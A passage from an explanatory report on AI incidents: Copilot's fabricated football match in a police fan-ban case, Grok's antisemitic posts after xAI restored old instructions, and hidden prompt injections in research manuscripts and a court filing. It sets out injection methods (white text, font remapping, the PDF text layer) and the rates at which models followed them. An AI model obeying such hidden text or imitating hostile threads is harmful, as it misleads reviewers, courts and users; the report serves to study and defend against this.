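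The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It did not publish the query or say exactly which claims Copilot supplied. If Copilot gave one-sided answers, the cause could have been its sources, its training or a leading question, and nobody can tell which without seeing the query.

People could have made at least one of the errors, the figure of 5,000 officers, without Copilot. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the West Midlands force, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Guildford called the figure a professional assumption about the total deployed over several days.

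### How much the false match mattered

The false match probably had little influence on the decision to ban the fans. The police had this false information for almost four weeks while still planning to admit the fans. They changed their position after the conversation with Dutch police on 1 October, and the UK Football Policing Unit, in a review, called the assessment of events in Amsterdam the "tipping point". The advisory group made its decision on 16 October after an oral briefing that did not include the match. The published passage about the match also contains no allegation of trouble, so it would have been a weak argument for a ban.

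It could have had some effect on 24 October, when the group reconsidered the question and had the written paper. The chair had described this as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". But the paper also contained the much more serious claims about Amsterdam.

Those claims deserve more attention than the football match. The gold commander had put some of them in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the first decision. According to the committee, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. Although the police did not repeat the inaccuracies in their briefing on 16 October, Cooke wrote that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. The committee does not give the date of the Copilot query about Amsterdam, so the query may have helped form the police's opinion or only supplied details for one they already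 held.

The police were also concerned because they expected large protests and had received credible intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against Maccabi's fans. They wanted to avoid a repeat of the disorder involving Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. The committee could not rule out political pressure. Neither the committee nor Cooke found evidence that antisemitism motivated the police, though the committee wrote that the force's failure to consult local Jewish people early enough gave some a basis for seeing the ban as antisemitic.

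Some accounts give the AI error a larger role in the ban. The statement in the Commons called the fictitious game one of the reasons cited for it. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that Copilot's false information led to the ban, but this summary is labelled as AI-generated. The entry also records that the force suspended its use of Copilot.

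Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told MPs that the police had overstated the threat from Maccabi's fans and understated the risk to them. She said she had lost confidence in Guildford (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief behind Maccabi Tel Aviv ban*), and he later retired. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has made no finding against any of them.

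### Unlawful advice and a false reason

The two outputs could contribute to unequal treatment in different ways. A landlord would break the law by following the chatbot's advice on vouchers. Police officers made the statement about West Ham part of a case against the fans, although it gave no advice and did not describe them.

A bias test could have caught the New York chatbot's error about housing vouchers. Anyone who knew the city's housing law could ask the chatbot about them, and ten people who did got the same answer. A filter for prejudiced language or a comparison of different groups would not have flagged Copilot's claim that two football clubs had played each other, because catching that error required someone to check whether the match took place.

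New York told business owners to double-check the chatbot's information, and Microsoft encourages Copilot users to review its sources. Having to check the answers defeats much of the purpose for a shopkeeper who uses the chatbot because the rules are hard to find. A police intelligence manager was in a far better position to check, but the error still got through.

### What each body kept

New York said on the chatbot's page that it would review questions to improve the answers and deal with harmful content, but would otherwise delete the data within 30 days. Staff may therefore have kept some conversations from March 2024, but the city has not published any conversations or the passages that the model received with them. The Markup's reports include several questions and answers, which are enough to prove that the chatbot was wrong but not to explain why. Outsiders can no longer repeat the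 questions because the city has taken the chatbot offline.

West Midlands Police kept better records of how the error spread than of how it began. The manager's email, the silver commander's plan and material from the gold meetings made it possible to trace the false match from 5 September to the written paper. Cooke still criticised the force's record keeping in general, because officers had written some important records long after the events.

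The worst gap in the evidence concerns Amsterdam, because nobody recorded the video meeting with Dutch police on 1 October. The officer who attended took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and did not keep the originals. The two forces now disagree about what the Dutch commanders said. Without the notes, investigators cannot reliably tell what the officer heard, what he misunderstood, and what Copilot or a colleague added later.

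In a replay test, an investigator runs the same request again with one part changed. Doing that here would require the manager's exact question and the web pages that Copilot retrieved. The IOPC's investigators have examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, including emails and intelligence research, so they may have the question. The email of 5 September could also show them what Copilot answered, but probably not which pages it used.

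## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X on 8 July 2025. xAI blamed old instructions that a software update had restored by mistake, and it published some of the text that Grok had received before the posts. New York City and West Midlands Police never published the text that the models in their cases received before giving false answers.

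Grok is available as a private chatbot and as a public account on X. Anyone can write "@grok" in a post, and the bot replies publicly in the same thread. Grok 3 generated the July posts, according to CBS News.

### From an upgrade to a shutdown

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". Over that weekend xAI changed Grok's system prompt, which the company had been publishing since May. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes new lines telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) adds that the prompt required Grok to substantiate such claims.

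The next table lists the main events in California time. The time of the prompt change comes from The Verge's report *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, and the times on 7 and 8 July come from xAI.

| July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces the improved Grok |
| 6 July | Gizmodo reports replies with an antisemitic theme |
| 6 July, 4:01 pm | xAI changes the published system prompt |
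| 7 July, about 11 pm | A code update restores the old instructions |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the posts and starts investigating |
| 8 July, 3:13 pm | xAI switches the bot off on X |
| 9 July | xAI releases Grok 4, as it had already planned |
| 12 July | xAI apologises and explains |

The update was live for about 16 hours.

### What Grok posted

Many of the posts concerned an X account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in floods at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named her as Steinberg and hinted that her surname explained her views. When asked what it meant, Grok said that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in left-wing activism against white people. Another user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem. Grok named Hitler and then approved of rounding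 people up and sending them to camps.

Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. It gave instructions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting him, according to Jewish Insider. Other posts insulted Polish politicians and Turkey's president (Maginative, 2025).

The posts about surnames were discriminatory because they held people's Jewish names against them. At least one was also false, because Steinberg did not exist. In *No, Grok, No*, a commentary from 9 July, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the Steinberg account as a troll's invention with stolen and AI-generated photos.

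xAI has not published a count of the offensive posts, so nobody outside the company knows how common they were among Grok's replies that day. Mowshowitz notes that the examples in circulation were cherry-picked, that users kept trying to provoke Grok, and that a message to Grok can contain invisible text that a screenshot does not show.

### Eleven old instructions

In a statement of 12 July, reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update added eleven lines of "deprecated" instructions, which xAI had meant to stop using.

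To find out which lines mattered, xAI ran ablations, tests in which an engineer removes part of a system and checks whether the fault remains. It identified three:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

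According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put an engaging answer ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

Some other lines may also have done harm, although xAI did not name them as causes. One required Grok to mention any news or world event related to a post, which might explain why it brought the Texas floods into an answer about a screenshot. Another barred links and citations, so readers had no sources to check.

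The eleven lines were not in the prompt that xAI had published. People who read that prompt on 8 July reasonably suspected its line about politically incorrect claims. Observers had wrongly made a similar guess about ChatGPT's flattery in April. xAI removed the suspected line after the posts and restored it on 15 July. By then Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3, so the lack of a second wave of such posts does not show that the line played no part in the first.

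xAI says it normally tests a new model on its own first, and then again with the bot's system prompt and tools, using the kinds of people who post on X. It did not say whether the update of 7 July went through these tests. Since the update changed the surrounding code and not the model, it may have skipped them. Afterwards, xAI deleted the eleven lines, rebuilt the system, replayed the threads that had produced the offensive posts, and added monitoring and checks before release.

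### How the instructions and the thread combined

On xAI's account, an offensive reply came about roughly as follows:

1. A user writes an extremist post, or a question that assumes an extremist view, and someone tags @grok in the thread.
2. xAI's code collects the thread for the model and adds the system prompt, which now includes the restored lines.
3. The model reads a hostile post along with an instruction to reflect its tone and be engaging. Another line tells the model not to worry about giving offence.
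4. The model writes a reply in the same spirit, and the bot posts it publicly.
5. Another user asks a follow-up question. The thread now includes Grok's own offensive reply, so the model has more of the same tone to reflect.

The fifth step could explain how Grok went from hinting about a surname to praising Hitler within a few replies in the Steinberg exchange. With each question, users invited Grok to go a little further than it had in its last answer.

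An instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless in a thread about gardening, and a model can read a hateful post without imitating it. But the lines xAI restored made strangers' posts a guide to how Grok should write, which gave those posts some of the authority that quoted text should normally lack.

Grok's antisemitic posts resulted from a misleading instruction by its operator, xAI, rather than from a prompt injection. Although xAI did not intend the result, the instruction to imitate extremist posts came from its own software, so those posts did not need to contain any command.

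Musk put more of the blame on users. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. Some users did goad the bot, and a few may have used hidden commands. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for.

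Outsiders did attack Grok in August 2026. Users put inflammatory text in their X profiles and got the bot to repeat it, including a false accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

A chatbot's explanation of its own faults is poor evidence, because a model has no record of changes to its code unless someone gives it one. On 8 July 2025, Grok's reply to one user said that Musk's changes had "dialed down the woke filters", and later output attributed its posts to "an earlier model iteration". Grok's output attributed the 2026 posts to a "prompt-injection glitch".

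### Was the model also at fault?

In August 2025 Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, answered a letter from members of the House of Representatives, calling the incident "a bug, plain and simple". According to Jewish Insider, which obtained her reply, she wrote that the incident involved no changes to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

On the day of the apology, however, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to keep Grok from being either too left-wing or "mechahitler". He added that he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

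Lim and Musk could both be right. In an invented example, xAI replays 100 threads from 8 July, and Grok 3 gives 30 antisemitic replies with the restored lines and one without them. Another company's model, given the same threads and lines, also gives only one. The lines would then have triggered the posts, but only in a model whose training had left it prone to write them. Lim could truthfully say that nobody had changed the model, and Musk that its training data was bad.

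The House members had asked why an observer should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights. Lim said that the weights had not changed, but this does not answer their question, because the patterns could have been there all along.

xAI also says that none of its other services were affected, and Mowshowitz found no reports of the private chatbot behaving in this way. So Grok's training was not enough to produce the posts under every prompt. But the private chatbot does not normally answer in the middle of a hostile public thread, which makes it a weak test of how the model handles one.

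### Replies from before the update

The restored instructions cannot explain everything that went wrong that week, because Gizmodo was already reporting strange replies on Sunday 6 July, the day before the code update. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes a thread in which a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. Grok answered yes and pointed to Jewish executives. It attributed part of this to critics and did not praise Hitler, so the update may still explain why the posts became much worse.

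The published prompt change is one possible cause of these earlier replies. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that xAI had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. Without those lines, the model could more easily treat a conspiracy theory from these sources as fact.

The timing may not fit this explanation. In another early exchange, Grok wrote that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Fortune linked that answer to the new prompt, which Lucas Hansen, a programmer who cofounded the nonprofit CivAI, dated to Monday 7 July. But an X user who discussed the answer at the time said the published prompts had not changed. If the user was right, xAI had either started using the new prompt before publishing it or changed something else, such as the sources Grok searched.

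Mowshowitz suspected fine-tuning. He was confident that the line about politically incorrect claims would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but he did not report testing this and wrote before xAI disclosed the eleven lines. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. The replies included plainly false claims, such as that second-hand smoke does not exist. There is no public evidence that xAI had trained Grok 3 on the replies by July, and Lim's letter denies that fine-tuning played any part in the incident.

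Some commentators suggested that the cause was emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad material makes a model behave badly on other subjects. That would fit the range of the posts, from antisemitism to instructions for a burglary. But imitation of whatever thread the model was in would also fit, and nobody has tested the emergent misalignment explanation on Grok 3.

### What would decide between the explanations

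*The New York Times* later used xAI's developer interface to test some of Grok's old system prompts on 41 political questions. With the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violence since 2016 (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025).

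The test shows that a prompt alone can change the political slant of Grok's answers, although not always in the direction its operator wants. It does not cover the posts of 8 July, because its questions came from an opinion survey rather than hostile threads.

There is also slight evidence that Grok 3 adapted its opinions to the user without any instruction to match the tone of a thread. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July 2026, in which the simulated user stated a political identity. Grok 3's answers averaged 9.24 on the audit's stance scale when the user claimed to be strongly liberal and 5.05 when moderately liberal. Grok 4.3's averaged 4.41 and 5.05. However, Grok 3 took a position in fewer than a third of its replies to these users, so its averages come from only 34 and 44 answers.

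Replaying the threads of 8 July and changing one part at a time would provide better evidence. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Replay of the same threads | If only the restored lines were at fault | If Grok 3's training also contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 without the eleven lines | Ordinary replies | Some antisemitic replies may remain |
| Another company's model with the eleven lines | Similar antisemitic replies | Far fewer |
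| An earlier version of Grok 3 with the eleven lines | Similar antisemitic replies | Far fewer, if recent training was the cause |

xAI has already done something like the first test, through its ablations and its replay of the threads. It reported that deleting the lines resolved the problem, but not how often the bot misbehaved with each line in place or removed. The company has not reported anything like the other two tests.

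xAI could also publish when it last used the eleven lines. At least one was not new in July, since The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* had quoted an instruction to be "extremely skeptical" in May. If Grok once ran with all eleven lines and did not praise Hitler, something else must have changed by July, such as the published prompt, the model or users' behaviour.

Researchers cannot easily reconstruct the July threads. *Asking Grok* (2026) analyses 169,137 pairs of user posts and Grok replies, but its data ends on 28 May 2025. *@GrokSet* (2026), another dataset of Grok's conversations on X, may lack the worst failures because moderators could have deleted them before collection. The paper therefore treats its measured rate of toxic replies as a lower bound.

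### The unauthorised edit of May 2025

xAI had published its system prompts in the first place because of an earlier incident. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, and the answer did not mention baseball. Courts and experts reject the claim that such a genocide is happening.

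On 15 May xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This was a clearer case than July's because the subject of the instruction appeared almost word for word in Grok's answers, whatever the question. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review.

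Three months earlier, users had found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague who "thought it would help", and the company removed the line.

Neither of xAI's promises in May prevented the July failure. A review of prompt changes can miss a code update that adds instructions elsewhere, and the published prompt did not include the instructions added in July.

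### Grok 4 looks itself up

The July posts soon caused another fault. Grok 4, released the day after them, had no surname, so if a user asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral meme about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. xAI described the problem on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes.

The search tool had worked as designed by returning a real meme about Grok, but the model mistakenly treated the joke as a fact about its own identity.

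Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought about controversial subjects. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI did not mention any instruction to do this in its explanation.

xAI fixed both faults with new lines in the prompt. One required answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Another told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI evidently did not consider the first line sufficient, because a note in the prompt added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

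### Questions from lawmakers and regulators

Lim's letter is the fullest answer xAI has given to lawmakers. A group of senators had sent the company more detailed questions, which appear in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office. They asked whether xAI limits bias in its training data and tests updates for antisemitism, and whether it had followed a different process for an update on 14 May, after which Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. Senator Jacky Rosen, who led the senators' letter, later said that xAI "failed to answer any of our questions", according to her office.

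Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation into Grok's insults, and Poland complained to the European Commission. Anadolu Agency's *GROK MERCEK ALTINDA* (2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said X had a duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess and reduce the risks Grok posed. No regulator appears to have published a finding on what caused the July posts.

A planned partnership between xAI and the US government fell apart after the posts, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, but within days of the posts the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. In 2026, when the Pentagon decided to use Grok on its networks, six Democratic senators cited the posts in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and asked what safeguards would stop Grok from promoting antisemitism there.

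## Hidden instructions in research papers and court filings

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 followed instructions that xAI's own software had supplied. That month, a newspaper reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers to get praise from any AI that reviewed them. In 2026, a man in Connecticut hid similar instructions in a court filing. Both cases were attempts at indirect prompt injection, like the hidden line in a job applicant's CV.

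### White text in 17 manuscripts

The newspaper Nikkei found the instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, where researchers post manuscripts before peer review. *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries and were mostly in computer science. The institutions included Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, and Columbia University and the University of Washington in the US (iAfrica). *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) counted 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions.

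The authors instructed an AI reviewer to be positive or to leave out weaknesses. They wrote the instructions in white on a white page or in tiny type so that a human reviewer would not notice them.

The Decoder reports that a KAIST professor called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper. A Waseda professor defended it as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI even where a conference bans it. That argument would be stronger if the hidden text had exposed those reviewers instead of asking for praise. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes an author who came to a similar view and, in hindsight, would have hidden an instruction that didn't benefit them, such as one telling the model to refuse the review.

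The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML* traces the idea to a social media post and a research paper from late 2024, both written to expose the weakness.

### The text layer

Software can extract the characters in a PDF without drawing the page. These characters form the text layer, which lets people search a document, copy from it or have a screen reader read it aloud. Extraction usually ignores colour and size, so white text on a white page comes out the same as black text. An AI application that reads PDFs this way gives the model the hidden text along with the rest of the paper, and there may be nothing to indicate that people cannot see it.

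A subtler method alters the font. Each character in a file has a code, and the font links that code to a shape on the page. An attacker who edits those links can make the page show an ordinary copyright notice while the underlying codes spell out an instruction. The notice is black and normal-sized, so a search for white or tiny text will miss the hidden instruction.

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) placed white text and tiny text above a paper's title and tested which tools picked them up. ChatGPT and PyMuPDF, a common program for extracting text, both did. Google's Gemini website did not, apparently because it read an image of the page. Mistral's document reader picked up the hidden text from a PDF but not from an image. Whether a hidden instruction reaches the model therefore depends on how the application reads files. Google's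 models were easy to sway when researchers gave them the text, but a reviewer who used the Gemini website in 2025 might have been safe.

### Reviews with and without the added text

To test whether such text works, Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference. Each model reviewed every paper with no added text, with a short text asking for high scores, and with one asking for low scores. The table shows the percentage of reviews by four of the models that recommended acceptance, including borderline cases. Human reviewers recommended acceptance 43% of the time.

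| Model | No added text | Text asking for high scores | Text asking for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 |

Mistral Medium accepted 99% of papers without hidden instructions, so a request for praise could raise its acceptance rate by only one percentage point. A request for low scores cut the rate to zero. Llama hardly reacted, but 56% of its ratings were scores that do not exist on the conference's form. The two other models that hardly reacted made this mistake even more often. Keuper speculates that a model's ability to follow instructions precisely makes it easier to manipulate.

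In this experiment, Keuper put the text in the prompt directly before the paper rather than hiding it inside the PDFs, so a model could easily take it for the reviewer's own request.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic attack. The study used the font method to hide one instruction at the start of 898 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. Twelve models reviewed each paper with and without the instruction. The next table covers the ICLR 2025 papers. The models scored these out of 10, and a score of 8 or more counted as a clear recommendation to accept. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

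| Model | Papers below 8 without hidden text | Of those, score rose | Of those, reached 8 or more | All papers raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 | 74.3 | 62.6 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.3 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

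The two Gemini models raised their scores for about three quarters of the papers they had scored below 8. But they had already given 8 or more to about 86% of papers, so the hidden text could help only the remaining 14% or so. Gemini 3 Flash initially gave lower scores to the NeurIPS 2022 papers, and the same instruction raised about 29% of all these papers to 8 or more.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely resisted the hidden instruction, and their small increases may partly be ordinary variation between two reviews of the same paper. However, Li and colleagues used only one instruction for this comparison. When they tried other wordings on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording affected the result more than the position of the text or the number of repetitions, so a model that resists one instruction may still follow another.

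Results for GPT-5-mini varied greatly with the set-up. In Keuper's test, its acceptance rate rose from 54% to 100%. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), it reviewed 1,441 papers, and a general instruction hidden with the font method raised its average score only from 6.86 to 7.21. The position of the text may explain much of this difference, since Keuper's instruction looked like part of the request and Zhu's was inside the paper. Zhu and colleagues also told the model to be critical and gave it reference papers for each score.

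More specific instructions had a larger effect. GPT-5-mini never gave a perfect 10 under the general instruction, but it did in 30% of cases when the hidden text specified that score. Under the same specific instruction, the older GPT-4o-mini gave a 10 in nearly 57% of cases.

### Reviewers that already favour acceptance

Human reviewers had given the papers in Zhu's study an average score of 5.70. GPT-5-mini's average was 1.16 points higher without any hidden instructions, and the general instruction raised it by another 0.35. Of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, the model scored 479 high enough for acceptance as a poster, the conference's lowest acceptance tier.

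When a model already scores papers highly, the effect of an injection can be hard to see. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test, on two papers, of the kind of hidden instruction found on arXiv. The model gave the papers average scores of 8.3 and 8 without the hidden text, so a favourable review with it would not show that the injection had worked. The model also kept listing weaknesses although the text told it not to.

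The reviewer's prompt can matter more than the hidden text. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act as an extremely critical reviewer, the share of papers that scored 8 fell from 50% to 7%. Lin found that hidden instructions did not change the output when the user explicitly asked for criticism. However, Lin's test was informal, and a careless reviewer might not ask for criticism.

In these studies, GPT-5.4, from March 2026, mostly resisted hidden instructions, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May, did not. These results do not support a general claim that current models resist such instructions, and developers have since released newer models. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) also found that automated review systems remain vulnerable to manipulation.

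AI reviews now reach decision-makers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that committee members at AAAI-26, another AI conference, saw an AI-generated review of every fully reviewed paper.

### Conferences that hid text of their own

ICML, a machine learning conference, learned of the hidden instructions after it had chosen its 2025 papers. It found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but did not reject them, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. ICML's *Publication Ethics* describes hiding text to obtain a favourable review as scientific misconduct, even though the conference had banned AI-written reviews. It compares the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not allowed to take one. ICML did not report whether the text had influenced any review.

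The rules for 2026 are stricter. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference can reject every paper by the same author over one injected instruction, even if some co-authors did not know about it. ICLR also classified hidden instructions as misconduct.

arXiv's best-known response to AI in 2026 concerned a different problem. Authors who post unchecked output from a language model, such as citations of papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports. That rule is aimed at text that a model wrote, not at text that authors wrote to influence one.

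ICML had meanwhile said that organisers could hide text to detect AI-written reviews, and in 2026 it did so. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain the method:

1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases, which make about 14 billion possible pairs.
2. They picked a random pair for each paper.
3. They hid an instruction in the PDF telling a language model to use both phrases in its review.
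4. They searched the reviews for each paper's pair, and a person checked every match.

A human reviewer would be very unlikely to use both phrases by chance. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

ICML acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models at all. It found 795 reviews that violated this agreement, about 1% of all reviews, written by 506 people. It rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The true number of violations was probably higher, because a reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the model's answer.

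In each of the 795 reviews, a model had apparently followed the hidden instruction, which is good evidence that hidden text can influence real peer review. In ICML's tests, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. GPT-5.4 resisted hidden instructions in Li's study, but ICML asked only for two harmless phrases. Perhaps models have learned to resist requests for praise rather than hidden text in general.

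NeurIPS used a similar trap in 2026, and one reviewer initially rejected a paper because of it. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, converts some PDFs to Word documents when he reviews, which made the hidden text visible. He thought the authors had planted it, but changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper (The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026)). The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers. Auer objects that such a trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it.

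### A lawsuit in Connecticut

On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion in the Connecticut Superior Court. It contained tiny white text instructing any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with the filing and help reverse a clerk's denial of Elliott's request for a default against the defendant.

*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the filings on paper. He ordered Elliott to explain why the court should not punish him. Elliott then hid more text in his filings, including a greeting on the morning of the hearing and a link to a video. He told the judge that he wrote the instructions as an "audit" of the court's AI systems because he doubted that anyone was reading his motions, and that the later messages were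 a joke.

Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the order of 6 August at length. Spader did not believe the explanation. He found that Elliott had repeatedly concealed text and compared the practice to contacting a judge without the other side's knowledge. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* adds that the conduct abused the filing process and was incompatible with the good faith that every filer must certify. Connecticut's AI rules, introduced in June, dealt with invented citations, so Spader relied on the court's general authority over its own proceedings.

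The sanction was mild. Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must bring his documents to the clerk's office on paper. He was not fined, and he may continue the case and still use AI to prepare his filings. The paper requirement is also a technical remedy, since paper has no text layer that could carry hidden instructions.

The instructions did not affect any ruling. Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, although he had used AI tools to check his legal authorities and to translate a Brazilian decision about a similar attempt. The defendant's lawyers might have put the motion through an AI tool, but there is no public sign that they did. The case is therefore evidence that someone attempted prompt injection, but not that the attempt produced a biased or false output.

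A court that summarised filings with AI would face a greater risk. Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, had warned a year earlier that text invisible to the judge could skew a summary. Techdirt reports that when lawyers tested this, only some models pointed out the hidden text.

### The sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

A model can notice hidden text and still act on it. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment with two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. Both showed five problems and an optional challenge, but the second version's text layer also contained several additions, including a sixth problem, a question about which AI model was reading, and a request involving a cryptographic signature.

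Howard gave each version of the quiz to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge on the ordinary quiz. On the altered quiz, they also solved the sixth problem correctly.

Neither Codex nor Claude carried out the signature request in the hidden text or visibly answered the question about its identity. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not as instructions. Claude explained that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness.

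Claude's choice is defensible, because the user had asked for a complete answer sheet and Claude disclosed where the problem came from. A student using a screen reader might also have encountered all six problems. Still, somebody other than the user had added to the assistants' work. The assistants may have treated the extra equation differently from the request for a signature because only the equation looks like part of a quiz. Howard ran each version only once with each assistant, so the experiment does not show how often this happens.

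### Would reading only the visible page help?

An application can turn each page into an image and read that instead of the text layer. This would have removed the white and tiny text in the manuscripts, Elliott's instructions and the sixth problem. It should also defeat the font method, because the image shows only the harmless notice. This takes more computing and introduces some misread characters, which matter in a paper full of equations. It would also disable the traps that ICML and NeurIPS set for reviewers.

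An application could also read both versions and warn the user when they differ. This keeps the more accurate text layer and would have alerted a reviewer or a teacher to the hidden material. Some differences will be harmless, such as errors in the text layer of a scanned document, so a person would have to check the warnings. Searching for known phrases is easier, and The Decoder notes that a Google search could find some of the manuscripts. However, an author can avoid detection by wording the instructions differently.

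None of this stops an instruction that is visible but easy to overlook, such as one in a footnote, or removes one that an assistant has already stored in its memory.

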